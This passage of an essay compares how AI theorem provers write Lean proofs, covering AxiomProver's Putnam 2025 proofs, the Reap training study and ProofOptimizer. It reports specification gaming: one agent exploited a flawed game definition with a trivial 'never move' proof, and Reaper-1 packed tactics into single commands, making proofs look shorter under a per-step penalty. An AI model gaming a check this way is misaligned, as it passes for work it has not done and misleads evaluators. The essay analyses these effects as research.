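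AxiomProver made each matrix the projection onto a line in three-dimensional space. Two such projections commute exactly when their lines are identical or perpendicular. So it is enough to find 2025 unit vectors, each perpendicular to its two neighbors and no others, with no two on the same line. The MAA, which runs the exam, uses the same projections in the first solution of its *Putnam 2025 Solutions* (2026).

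Most of AxiomProver's 960 lines check that such a circle of vectors exists. Axiom remarks that a human mathematician would wave their hands at this part and call it intuitive. The official solution shows why the checking matters, because it skips a step. It picks the vectors one at a time, each perpendicular to the one before, and avoids the finitely many directions that are parallel or perpendicular to earlier vectors. The last vector must be perpendicular to both the first and the second-to-last, so only its sign can be chosen. The solution never checks that this vector isn't also perpendicular to one of the others.

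That can happen. With six vectors instead of 2025, the rule allows the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the sixth is perpendicular to the second. Lean would not accept the proof without a repair, but the repair is easy: avoid finitely many more directions when picking the second-to-last vector.

In A3, Alice and Bob start with a string of n zeros. They take turns changing one digit by 1. Every digit must stay 0, 1 or 2, and no string may appear twice. Alice goes first, and a player who can't move loses.

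Bob always wins. In the official solution, he changes the first nonzero digit from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. This rule groups all the strings except the starting one into pairs. Whenever Alice moves to a string in a new pair, Bob moves to its partner, so he always has a reply. There are only finitely many strings, so Alice eventually runs out of moves. Axiom says AxiomProver's strategy is equally simple to carry out but doesn't describe it. A proof could not play out every game, because the theorem covers every n and there are already 59,049 strings of ten digits.

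The Lean proof still has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems. A formal version has to define legal moves, strategies and winning, and these definitions can change the problem. In Baudart and colleagues' first Rocq version, a strategy could decline to move. Their agent exploited this with a trivial proof based on never moving. It then spent about nine hours on a strengthened statement before concluding that the definitions were flawed. The researchers pointed it to AxiomProver's formal statement, in which a player has to produce a legal move, and it found a real proof in about an hour. A formal proof can therefore be short because its statement is weaker than it looks.

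### Rows and columns

B4 takes an n-by-n matrix of nonnegative whole numbers. Every entry above the diagonal from bottom left to top right is 0, and one step right or down either leaves the entry unchanged or raises it by 1. If S is the sum of the entries and N is the number of nonzero entries, contestants must prove that

S ≤ (n + 2)N/3.

One of Axiom's mathematicians found a proof that can be explained with a picture. It takes the first diagonal that contains a nonzero entry and matches each position on it with a different entry equal to 1, so there are at least as many 1s as positions on that diagonal. MAA's first solution uses a similar count. It subtracts 1 from every nonzero entry, deletes the first row and column, and repeats the argument on the smaller matrix.

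An even shorter proof, by a user of the Art of Problem Solving forum, appears in Bhargava, Kedlaya and Ng's *Solutions to the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2025). Make one copy of the matrix with the nonzero entries of each row in reverse order, and another with those of each column in reverse order. Then add all three. For n = 3, one example is:

```
0 0 1     0 0 1     0 0 3     0 0 5
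0 1 2  +  0 2 1  +  0 2 2  =  0 5 5
1 2 3     3 2 1     1 1 1     5 5 5
```

All the nonzero totals here equal n + 2 = 5. In general, no total can exceed n + 2, because the three numbers in row i and column j are at most i + j − n, n + 1 − j and n + 1 − i, which sum to n + 2. Reversing the entries doesn't change their sum, so the entries of the three matrices add up to 3S. Since N positions are nonzero, 3S ≤ (n + 2)N. The proof also explains the bound, since 3 is the number of matrices and n + 2 is the largest possible total at one position.

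AxiomProver's proof has 1,061 lines. Axiom describes it as a tedious bookkeeping argument about rows and columns that relies mainly on four lemmas and has a completely different structure from the human proof. Of the five problems, this is the best candidate for a brute-force idea. But n can be any whole number from 2 up, so the proof can't list every matrix, and the four lemmas must state something general. Axiom doesn't explain what they are. If one of them gives a lower bound on the number of 1s, the proof has more in common with the official solution than Axiom's description suggests.

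The problem also fits the selection argument because Axiom expected the picture to be painful to formalize, and the case analysis used only 249,000 tokens, while each of the other eleven proofs used between 2 and 21 million. However, AxiomProver didn't find the case analysis until after the exam, and the token count may leave out earlier failed attempts.

### A victory of brute force?

A6 defines a sequence by b(0) = 0 and b(n + 1) = 2b(n)² + b(n) + 1, so it begins 0, 1, 4, 37, 2776. For every k ≥ 1, contestants must show that b(2ᵏ⁺¹) − 2b(2ᵏ) is divisible by 2²ᵏ⁺² but not by 2²ᵏ⁺³. For k = 1, the difference is 2776 − 8 = 2768 = 16 × 173, which is divisible by 16 but not by 32.

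Nearly everyone at Axiom failed to solve the problem. One of the company's mathematicians recognized it as a question about 2-adic numbers, where a number is small if a high power of 2 divides it. He had the right idea and expected to need power series, but he didn't finish. AxiomProver completed a 588-line proof in 259 minutes. Axiom headed its account "Victory of Brute Force" and called the way the proof differentiates power series clunky and unlike anything a human would write.

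Another solution in Bhargava and colleagues' collection suggests why anyone would differentiate here at all. Let f(x) = 2x² + x + 1, so that each term of the sequence is f of the previous one. Let F be the polynomial that applies f 2ᵏ times, and let A = F(0) = b(2ᵏ). Applying F again gives F(A) = b(2ᵏ⁺¹). If B is the slope of F at 0, then

F(A) = A + BA + A² · (a multiple of 4).

Subtracting 2A leaves (B − 1)A + A² · (a multiple of 4). By induction, 2ᵏ⁺¹ is the highest power of 2 that divides A and the highest that divides B − 1, so the highest power of 2 that divides (B − 1)A is 2²ᵏ⁺². For example, when k = 1, A = 4 and B = 5, so the product is 16. The remaining term is divisible by 2²ᵏ⁺⁴, so adding it doesn't change the highest power of 2 that divides the sum.

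The exponent 2k + 2 thus comes from k + 1 factors of 2 in the value of F at 0 and k + 1 more in its slope minus 1. AxiomProver's derivatives may serve the same purpose, though this isn't clear from Axiom's account. If they do, the proof has an insightful idea, and "brute force" describes only its clumsy execution. Human proofs of A6 aren't always elegant either. MAA's first solution uses two inductions and about a page of algebra with remainders.

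### What the lengths can show

Axiom Math publishes the length and generation time of each proof:

| Problem | Main idea of AxiomProver's proof | Lines | Theorems | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | A fixed reply to every move | 1,333 | 78 | 165 |
| A4 | Projections onto lines in three dimensions | 960 | 32 | 107 |
| A5 | Cutting at the largest or smallest number | 2,054 | 52 | 518 |
| A6 | 2-adic power series | 588 | 28 | 259 |
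| B4 | Case analysis of rows and columns | 1,061 | 23 | 112 |

Using line counts to identify brute force would misjudge both the shortest of the five proofs, which Axiom called a victory of brute force, and the longest, which uses the same idea as human solvers.

A proof could also be long because it contains leftovers from the search, such as facts that it establishes but never uses. In *LeanPolish*, Bourigault (2026) ran a program that deletes these leftovers and tries shorter tactics. In one pass, it removed 19.7% of the tokens from another prover's miniF2F proofs but only 1.3% from AxiomProver's Putnam proofs. So AxiomProver's proofs contain little waste of this kind, though the program can't find a better approach to a problem.

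Liu and colleagues compared four systems' proofs after removing comments and blank lines. Harmonic's Aristotle did not solve A5 or B4.

| Problem | Aristotle | Seed-Prover 1.5 | AxiomProver | Numina-Lean-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 103 | 927 | 1,089 | 422 |
| A4 | 291 | 1,095 | 825 | 605 |
| A5 | – | – | 1,878 | 3,263 |
| A6 | 123 | 881 | 468 | 835 |
| B4 | – | 628 | 993 | 648 |

On A3, the longest proof is more than ten times the length of the shortest. Liu and colleagues note that Aristotle has a built-in advantage because its step-by-step construction tends to produce very short proofs. The number of lemmas varies just as much. For A6, Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026) count 38 lemmas in Seed-Prover's proof, 28 in AxiomProver's and 37 in Numina's in *MechMath*. Their own system used four in one mode and one in another.

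The comparison shows that shorter Lean proofs of B4 exist, but it doesn't show whether they use the picture, the reversals or a more compact case analysis. None of these papers classifies the proofs by the idea they use.

### Training or search?

As with B1, no published account links AxiomProver's style to its reward. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a secondhand summary of Axiom's work, mentions reinforcement learning on Lean data. Axiom was also describing its own product and chose which contrasts between people and machine to highlight.

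Search can favor easily formalized arguments even if training does not. A system that keeps trying until Lean accepts a proof will publish the one that passed and omit its failed attempts at more elegant arguments. This is the same selection as in the two-style model, except that it determines which proofs are published without changing the system's weights.

Three systems solved all twelve problems using general-purpose models with no further training as provers: Numina-Lean-Agent, LEAP (built on Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the system in Li, Zhu and Ren's *MerLean-Prover* (2026), which uses Claude Opus 4.7. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experienced Mathlib contributors often find agents' proofs verbose and too reliant on low-level tactics. So models can produce proofs in this style without specialized prover training. Proof-checked rewards may still contribute to it, since the developers of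 general-purpose models may have used them too.

### Counting approaches

A single proof per problem is also a small sample of a system's usual behavior. Li and colleagues ran MerLean-Prover eight times on each of four graduate-level theorems, and it succeeded every time. For one of them, the Banach–Stone theorem from functional analysis, the final plan contained about 16 statements on average. In a separate pilot run on this theorem, the plan grew to 58 statements and took 17 hours. The researchers suspect that the system had settled on an approach with little support in Mathlib. The pilot run alone would give a misleading picture of how the system usually proves the theorem.

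In Gavin Zhao's thread, Myers proposed repeated sampling, which would address this problem. He suggested recording how often each approach appeared and how long it took to find, and he thought it would help to already have a list of the essentially different human solutions. Myers sees such comparisons as a reason to keep testing AI on new competitions even when it will probably solve every problem.

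The published solutions already provide a start on such a list. For B4, they include:

- removing one layer of the matrix at a time and counting the 1s;
- taking a matrix whose nonzero entries have the largest possible average and showing that, unless it has a particular triangular form, one could raise the average further;
- reversing the rows and columns.

The solutions to A5 include cutting at the largest or smallest number, a recursion on the last number, and a direct matching between the permutations that fit two patterns. AxiomProver's case analysis might be a laborious version of the first approach, or it might need its own category. Someone would have to read the four main lemmas to decide.

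If a system used case analysis in half of its proofs of B4, a sample of 100 independent proofs would estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Qiu and colleagues spent $7.69 and $20.10 on their two proofs of B4, so 100 proofs at those prices would cost roughly $770 to $2,000. Classifying the proofs would probably take more effort than generating them, since many would be hundreds of lines long.

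To test the selection argument, researchers would have to extend Myers's proposal in two ways. They would have to classify the failed attempts too, because an approach's acceptance rate depends on how often the system tried it. They would also have to run the same system with the model as it was before reinforcement learning, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the search.

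## How one prover's style changed during training

*Reap* compares one prover's proofs from before and after reinforcement learning, a comparison missing from the inequality, geometry and Putnam results. It counts the kinds of tactics in proofs by Reaper-1, a prover with 1.7 billion parameters, from the end of supervised fine-tuning through five stages of reinforcement learning. However, the training signal combined a proof-checked reward with a penalty for every step.

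### A search that charges for each step

Reaper-1 writes a proof one command at a time, and a tree search selects which commands to build on. Each point in the tree is a proof state, which lists the known facts and the goals still to prove. The model proposes six commands for a state, Lean runs them, and the search discards any that fail. Each command that succeeds leads to a new state. If a command splits a goal into several, the search has to prove them all.

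The model also estimates how many more steps a proof needs. If a command leads to a state with an estimated r steps to go, the search scores the command 0.99ʳ, plus a bonus for commands that the model rates as likely and the search has rarely tried. A state one step from the end scores 0.99 and a state ten steps away scores 0.90, so the preference for short proofs is mild. When a goal splits, the hardest unfinished part determines the estimate.

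Each command counts as one step, regardless of its length or how much computation Lean needs to check it. Hubert and colleagues used the same penalty for each step in AlphaProof to encourage short proofs. When a proof split into branches, they counted only the steps in the longest one, which rewards the model for splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

Reaper-1 first learned to imitate steps from existing Lean proofs, mainly those in Mathlib. It then went through five stages of expert iteration, RL1 to RL5, on about 25,000 competition problems. In the first four stages it attempted every problem, with a search budget that doubled each time, from 512 to 4,096 simulations (passes through the search tree). RL5 instead used 25 small batches, 8,192 simulations and eight attempts per problem. In its last 12 batches, the researchers kept at most the two lowest-cost proofs of each theorem.

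### The same 151 problems at three stages

The researchers tested the fine-tuned model, RL4 and RL5 on the 244 problems in miniF2F, giving each the same search budget and 32 searches per problem. They compared style only on the 151 problems that all three solved, because a stronger prover solves harder problems, which tend to need longer proofs. For each problem, they used the proof from the first successful search.

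| | Fine-tuned | RL4 | RL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 244 | 152 | 191 | 195 |
| Mean steps per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Median steps per proof | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Proofs with only one step | 23% | 49% | 49% |
| Mean states in the search tree | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |

RL5's lower average comes from the longest proofs, since half of RL4's proofs already had at most two steps. The comparison also leaves out more than 40 problems that only the trained versions could solve, and a change of approach might matter most on those.

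The study classifies each step by its outermost tactic. Between fine-tuning and RL4, automation rose from 25.5% to 32.9% of steps, and case analysis and induction rose from 2.1% to 7.3%. The selection argument predicts this kind of change. Between RL4 and RL5, however, automation fell to 22.2%, while steps that introduce an intermediate claim rose from 15.9% to 35.3%. Most of these steps use the tactic `have`, which states a claim and adds it to the known facts once it is proved. The researchers suggest that the model was increasingly organizing its proofs around useful intermediate results.

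Percentages can be misleading here, because the total number of steps was falling. Multiplying them by the mean number of steps gives the average count per proof:

| Steps per proof | Fine-tuned | RL4 | RL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Case analysis and induction | 0.5 | 0.8 | – |
| Intermediate claims | – | 1.8 | 1.8 |

RL5 therefore introduced no more intermediate claims per proof than RL4, at least as separate steps. Their share of all steps doubled because proofs had fewer steps of other kinds. Automation also became less frequent per proof at both stages, even though its share rose at first. Only case analysis and induction clearly became more common in the first part of training, and induction is often the natural way to prove a theorem.

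### Several operations in one step

Some of the missing steps had moved inside other steps. Here is a small example of how that can happen:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : x = 1 ∨ x = 2) : x ^ 2 - 3 * x + 2 = 0 := by
  rcases h with h | h
  · norm_num [h]
  · norm_num [h]
```

The tactic rcases splits the proof into the cases x = 1 and x = 2, and norm_num, which evaluates numerical expressions, finishes each one. This takes three steps. One can also write all of it as a single command:

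```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : x = 1 ∨ x = 2) : x ^ 2 - 3 * x + 2 = 0 := by
  rcases h with h | h <;> norm_num [h]
```

The symbol <;> joins two tactics and runs the second on every goal the first leaves. The mathematics is the same and Lean does the same work, but Reap counts the pair as one step.

RL5 wrote many more commands like this. The share of steps containing <;> rose from 4.5% at RL4 to 23.9% at RL5, and the share containing a whole nested proof rose from 3.8% to 17.5%. The median step grew from 23 characters to 66. Calls to norm_num, counted wherever they appeared, rose from 23.4 to 48.1 per 100 steps, and calls to simp rose from 13.8 to 30.2. The fall in automation is partly due to how steps were classified, because a claim proved by a call to norm_num counted as an intermediate claim, not as automation.

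Lean's running time did not fall in proportion to the number of steps. Over all the searches, including failed ones, Lean ran 24.6 million commands for the fine-tuned model in a total of 699 hours, 18.0 million for RL4 in 1,067 hours, and 6.0 million for RL5 in 805 hours. RL5 used a third as many commands as RL4 but took three quarters of the time. It also took longer than the fine-tuned model, which used four times as many commands.

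### Two proofs about sums of cubes

The study includes two proofs of a miniF2F theorem, one from RL4 and one from RL5. The theorem is that the sum of the cubes of 0, 1, …, n − 1 equals the square of the sum of those numbers.

The textbook proof is by induction. Write T for 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1), which equals n(n − 1)/2. Including the next number, n, adds n³ to the sum of cubes. It also changes the square from T² to (T + n)², an increase of

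2nT + n² = n²(n − 1) + n² = n³.

Both sides grow by the same amount, so they stay equal. One can also picture a square of side T gaining an L-shaped border of area n³.

RL4's proof has more than fifty commands. It begins with induction, then repeatedly rearranges the algebra with `simp`, `ring` and similar tactics. Partway through it starts a second induction, and later it splits into cases several times. The line `have this := this` only restates an earlier fact. Near the end, the proof replaces the sum with its formula and calls `grind` with a list of algebraic facts.

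RL5's proof has fewer than twenty commands. It starts with induction, uses the induction hypothesis immediately, expands the square, and replaces the sum with its formula. After more rearranging, it splits into the cases n = 2m and n = 2m + 1 and finishes both with grind. Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so the proof needs the case split to establish that n(n − 1) is even. Mathlib also has the formula in the form 2T = n(n − 1), which would have avoided the division.

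The second proof is clearly better because a reader can follow its plan. Most of the improvement is real, since only the last command packs a case split and its solution together. But training made the argument tidier without adding a new idea. Both proofs rest on the textbook idea of induction plus the formula for T, and neither suggests the picture of the border.

The example also does little to support the claim about intermediate results. RL5's proof contains no `have`, and the two in RL4's proof restate known facts. So counting uses of `have` is a poor way to count ideas, and the study does not report how many of the claims in other proofs were substantial.

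### Better organization or more packing?

If packing were the whole explanation, the number of steps would fall while the number of tactics, counting those nested inside steps, stayed the same. The study reports the average number of tactics per step, so one can estimate the number per proof:

| | Fine-tuned | RL4 | RL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean steps per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Tactics per step | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.80 |
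| Tactics per proof | 29.9 | 15.5 | 14.6 |

By this estimate, the proofs really did get shorter between fine-tuning and RL4, since they lost half their steps and the remaining steps were no denser. Between RL4 and RL5, the number of steps again fell by more than half, but the number of tactics fell by only about 6%. Counts of individual tactics also changed little: norm_num appeared about 2.6 times per proof at RL4 and 2.5 times at RL5, and simp about 1.5 and 1.6 times. Uses of have, including nested ones, rose from about 1.8 to 2.2 per proof, so better organization may explain part of the second drop in proof length, but most of it came from packing more tactics into each step.

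The estimate is rough because it counts a trivial rewrite and a call to `grind` as one tactic each, and because a few very long proofs strongly affect the averages. The number of tactics fell sharply in the sum-of-cubes example, so other proofs must have gained tactics or stayed about the same.

The text of the proofs supports the same conclusion. Over the 25 batches of RL5, the median proof went from seven steps to five but grew from 272 characters to 514. The batches contained different theorems, so some of this growth may be due to harder theorems.

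Some of this packing may just be normal Lean style, and it isn't necessarily a bad habit. People usually write the proof of an intermediate claim directly inside the `have` command. Before fine-tuning, the researchers split such commands so that the model would learn to state the claim in one step and prove it in later ones, because the search needs separate goals to be visible. This is partly why only 1.5% of the fine-tuned model's steps contained a nested proof. RL5 partly undid that preparation when it put claims and their proofs back together.

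The researchers acknowledge that the model increasingly exploits commands that package several operations, which makes a proof appear to take less work without necessarily reducing the computation. Their term for the overall change, "search-interaction compression", is accurate. The further conclusion that the model got better at choosing intermediate results is based mainly on the rising share of `have` and a few examples.

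One could test that conclusion by unpacking every command into single tactics and deleting the ones the proof doesn't need. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) already deletes unneeded steps during training by removing a step, checking whether the rest of the proof still works, and repeating. In one run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one step. One proof, of the identity x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), shrank from 30 commands to three. RL4's proof about cubes might also shrink a good deal. If so, much of RL5's advantage would be that it had learned to leave out useless steps.

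### What caused the packing?

RL5 differed from the earlier stages in several ways, so comparing it with RL4 can't isolate a cause. The rule of keeping only the most efficient proofs took effect at the fourteenth batch, too late to have started the change. During the first ten batches, the median length of the commands the model tried had already grown from 29 characters to 79. It reached 94 when the rule began and then stayed about level.

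The penalty for each step can't be the whole explanation either, because it applied from RL1 onward and RL4 still wrote mostly simple commands. But RL5 had many more rounds in which a habit could build up. Over its 25 batches, the share of steps containing <;> rose from 3.0% to 23.2%. In the two-style model of expert iteration, a constant advantage of about 10% per batch would be enough to produce this rise.

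This advantage came from shortening proofs, because a proof with fewer steps is easier for a tree search to find. With six candidates at each state, there are 216 possible sequences of three commands and about 60 million sequences of ten. A successful packed command can therefore make up for many failed ones, even if the search doesn't penalize extra steps. A larger search budget and more attempts also give the model more chances to produce a packed command that works. Long commands fail more often, and Lean's acceptance rate for the model's commands fell from 50% to 27% over the first ten batches, so a reward for each valid command would have discouraged packing.

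In the study's one experiment on the per-step penalty, the researchers turned off the trained model's estimate of the remaining steps and ran the prover again. It solved 193 problems instead of 195, and on the problems it solved both with and without the estimate, the average proof grew only from 16.5 steps to 17.4. (These averages are higher than the 5.2 above because they cover more problems and all successful searches.) But the model had already been trained with the penalty, so measuring the penalty's effect on its proof style would require training a second model without it.

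Reap is only indirect evidence about a pure proof-checked reward, because the search and the step count influenced which of the proofs that passed Lean's check the model learned from. The evidence also comes from a single training run of one small model, so another run might have produced a different style.

### Signs of similar changes in other provers

AlphaProof's published proofs also pack many steps into single commands. In the two-command proof of the 2020 olympiad inequality that Hubert and colleagues printed, the first command calls linarith five times. Some of its Putnam proofs are much denser, with calls to automation nested inside long expressions. This fits the idea that penalizing each command encourages packing, but the researchers did not report whether commands became denser during training.

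The design of a prover can limit packing. NanoProof also rewards short proofs, but Kripner and Straka capped each command at 24 tokens and split compound commands in the fine-tuning data. An earlier prover, in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), learned in Lean from the fastest-running proof its search found, so putting three slow tactics into one command would save no time. Neither study tracked the use of individual tactics during training, so they don't show whether these design choices led to a different style.

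Proofs can also get longer during training. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mean proof length rose from 10.2 tactics in an early round of expert iteration to 16.7 in a later one. The tactics also became slightly longer, with fewer of the shortest ones, though their lengths remained varied. Xin and colleagues see this as a sign that the prover could handle harder theorems. But before each round they also removed problems that had become easy, so the later proofs came from harder problems. Without a fixed set of problems like Reap's 151, we can't tell how much the style changed.

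A prover can learn to write longer commands even when steps aren't penalized. In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025), researchers trained a prover on pairs of tactics to prefer valid ones. They believe the valid tactics in these pairs happened to be longer, so the model learned to write longer tactics that were not necessarily more useful. A similar correlation in Reap's data could have contributed to its packing.

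*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) examines the shape of proofs instead of their length, comparing how much work each part needs when a tactic splits a goal into exactly two. In the fine-tuning data for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 51% of proofs were balanced and 35% had most of the work in the second part. After reinforcement learning, the prover's own proofs on the same problems were 56% balanced and 29% had most of the work in the second part. The paper suggests that committing to a split is harder for a model when the difficult part comes later, so training reinforces such proofs less often. If so, training selects proofs that are easier to produce, as in the two-style model, but the selection concerns the order of the work, not how insightful the proof is. The study used the fine-tuning data as a stand-in for the earlier model, whose own proofs may have differed.

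A narrower range of approaches would be another sign of selection. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) found that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved 42 miniF2F problems whether it had 32 or 64 attempts at each. When he varied the prompt and the first tactic from a fixed list, it solved 60 with 64 attempts. Burton attributes the prover's narrow habits to reinforcement learning. He points out that the base model solved nothing, and that Goedel-Prover, which had only supervised fine-tuning, solved about 10 fewer problems when given similar prompts. But Goedel-Prover is a different model, so reinforcement learning may not explain the contrast. Burton also did not test the fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which He, Fried and Welleck used as their starting point, so the narrowing could have begun during fine-tuning.

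Some evidence also suggests that accepted proofs contain less automation than a prover's attempts. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public service for finding Lean proofs, compared the tactics in its system's trial steps with those in its accepted proofs. The tactic obtain, which unpacks a known fact, made up 1.5 times as large a share of all tactics in accepted proofs as in trial steps. The shares of the automated tactics norm_num, ring and nlinarith were only 0.6 to 0.7 times as large.

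A model that learned from those accepted proofs might come to use less automation. The selection argument would predict the opposite if brute-force proofs were easier to get accepted. But a system may call nlinarith many times just to see whether it works, and the final proof contains at most the calls that did. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether an insightful proof is more likely to succeed than a brute-force proof of the same theorem.

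## Training models to produce shorter proofs

Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO concerns the points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1, where n is at least 3. Contestants must cover these points with n different lines and find how many can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to either axis or to the line x + y = 0. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, and the proof depends mostly on one idea. The points form a triangle with 3(n − 1) points on its boundary. A line that doesn't run along a side meets the boundary at most twice, so n such lines cover at most 2n boundary points, which is too few when n ≥ 4. Some line must therefore run along a side, and that line isn't sunny. Removing it leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny ones. Repeating this leaves only n = 3 to check.

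ByteDance's Seed-Prover needed 4,357 lines of Lean for this problem. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) report that this proof is 16 times as long as the informal version by character count. They argue that because provers are rewarded only for correctness, their proofs come out convoluted, full of redundant steps, or dependent on strong automation where a simple step would do. They did not test this explanation by examining a prover from before reinforcement learning, but they did train a second model to shorten proofs as a remedy.

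### How ProofOptimizer works

ProofOptimizer takes a proof that Lean already accepts and tries to write a shorter one. It measures length in tokens, which are roughly the words, numbers and symbols of the Lean code, ignoring comments and line breaks. This measure is harder to game than the step count in *Reap*, because joining two tactics into one command barely lowers the token count.

The model has 7 billion parameters. Before it sees a proof, a Lean tool deletes tactics that leave the goals and known facts unchanged. To build the training data, the researchers extracted 518,000 small theorems from outlines of longer proofs and dropped the 41% that a fixed list of automatic tactics could prove. Goedel-Prover-V2 then proved 145,000 of the rest, and the researchers trained the model to shorten those proofs.

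The researchers trained the model in two ways. In expert iteration, the model writes four shorter versions of each proof, and Lean checks them. The shortest valid version becomes a training example if it is at least 20% shorter than the original, and it also becomes the starting point for the next round. In reinforcement learning, a new proof y of a theorem whose old proof is x earns

R(x, y) = (|x| − |y|)/|x| if y is valid and no longer than x, and 0 otherwise,

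where |x| is the length of x. Cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 earns 0.75, and cutting it to 20 earns 0.9. A failed attempt earns the same as an unchanged proof, so the model has nothing to lose by trying a drastic cut.

The first version of the paper, which Gu and colleagues posted in October 2025, gives this formula with the wrong sign, as (|y| − |x|)/|x|. Under that formula, the cut from 200 tokens to 50 would earn −0.75, less than a failed attempt. The conference version corrects the sign. The trained models did shorten proofs, so the error was almost certainly only in the text.

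The researchers apply the trained model repeatedly. It makes many attempts to shorten a proof, Lean checks them, and the shortest valid one becomes the input for the next round.

### How much shorter the proofs became

The researchers tested this on Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs of 194 miniF2F problems and 75 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean. The first six rounds used 64 attempts per proof and the last two used 1,024.

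| Average length in tokens | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original proofs | 334 | 1,468 |
| Without idle tactics | 302 | 1,359 |
| After one round | 144 | 1,123 |
| After six rounds | 104 | 969 |
| After eight rounds | 75 | 811 |

Proofs shrank by an average of 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench. Average proof length fell less, by 78% and 45%, because long proofs affect that average more and shrank by smaller percentages.

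Reinforcement learning made single attempts much better but reduced their variety. The researchers started it from the model produced by two rounds of expert iteration, so its results can be compared with those of a third round. The table gives the average reduction in proof length after removing idle tactics, for one attempt and for the best of 32.

| Training | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
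|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| A third round | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning instead | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

On PutnamBench, going from 1 attempt to 32 improved the best result by 18 percentage points after expert iteration but only 6 after reinforcement learning. The best of 32 attempts was worse after reinforcement learning than before it. He, Fried and Welleck found the same loss of rarer successes when they trained a prover on correctness alone, so adding length to the reward did not prevent it. Gu and colleagues used the expert-iteration model for repeated shortening.

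The researchers also shortened four of Seed-Prover's IMO proofs, using about 3,000 hours of GPU time on each. The proof about sunny lines went from 36,478 tokens to 20,506, a cut of 44%, and the other three were cut by slightly more than half. A whole proof was too long for the model, so it worked on one lemma at a time. The researchers kept the statement of every lemma, so this kind of shortening can't replace a roundabout plan with a better one. The shortened proof about sunny lines still had all 80 of its theorems, and Lean took 392 seconds to check it instead of 400.

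### Better ideas or stronger automation?

The paper's appendices show nine proofs before and after shortening. None of the shorter versions contains a mathematical idea that the longer one lacked. About half are easier to follow, though, because the model removed clutter around an existing idea.

One example is Problem A1 of the 1968 Putnam, which asks for a proof that 22/7 − π is the integral of x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1. The original has 1,097 tokens. It divides the polynomials, splits the integral into parts and evaluates each part with several lemmas. The shorter proof has 76 tokens. It states the result of the division,

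x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) = x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²),

and leaves the integration to automation. A reader loses little, because the division was the step that mattered.

Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO is a more surprising case. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

The original proof gives nlinarith 18 hints and the shortened one gives it six: the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a, and the three products of two factors such as (a + b − c)(c + a − b). Those six are exactly what the following identity needs. The left-hand side of the inequality equals

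½[(b + c − a)(c + a − b)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(a + b − c)(c − a)² + (a + b − c)(b + c − a)(a − b)²].

Each term is one of the products times one of the squares. The shortened proof doesn't state the identity, but a reader could work it out from the hints. That would be much harder with twelve irrelevant hints mixed in. Lean also checks the shorter proof almost five times as fast.

Other examples go the opposite way. In one, shortening turned a structured proof into a brute-force one. The problem was the 1984 AIME problem about 98 consecutive numbers, which OpenAI's early prover had solved by expanding two sums term by term. Goedel-Prover-V2's proof first showed that the nth number is the starting value plus n, then used this to evaluate both sums. ProofOptimizer replaced these steps with two commands, a simp_all that expands the sums and a linarith that solves the resulting equation. Lean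 took 10.8 seconds to check the shortened proof, compared with 0.9 seconds for the original.

In another problem, two numbers have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, and the task is to prove that their sum is at least 72. Writing them as 8s and 8t, where s and t have no common factor, gives st = 14. So s + t is 9 or 15, and the smallest sum is 8 × 9 = 72. The original proof instead goes through the 71 possible values of the first number and rules out 69 of them before trying any values of the second. The shortened proof skips this step and checks every pair, which takes 75 seconds instead of 5.

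Automation sometimes replaces a brute-force proof with one that is equally uninformative. One example is the theorem that if x is a negative integer and 24x leaves remainder 15 on division by 1199, then x ≤ −449. The original proof checks every value from −448 to −1, and the shortened proof is the single word `omega`. Neither proof uses the fact that 24 × 50 is 1 more than 1199, which implies that x leaves remainder 15 × 50 = 750 on division by 1199. The largest negative number that does so is 750 − 1199 = −449.

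Nine examples are too few to show how common each outcome is, but Gu and colleagues report that a significant number of miniF2F proofs shrank to a single step, usually an automatic tactic.

In a similar experiment, Bourigault fine-tuned a model on edits made by her program LeanPolish, which shortens proofs under a rule that generally stops automation from replacing tactics that name a lemma or spell out a case structure. The model learned to shorten proofs without learning the rule. When it edited AxiomProver's Putnam proofs, 526 of the 753 accepted edits that used LeanPolish's own list of tactics broke the rule, commonly by replacing an explicit term with automation. With the rule enforced, the edits removed 2.38% of tokens instead of 3.65%. Given a few examples instead of fine-tuning, the same model mostly deleted redundant lines.

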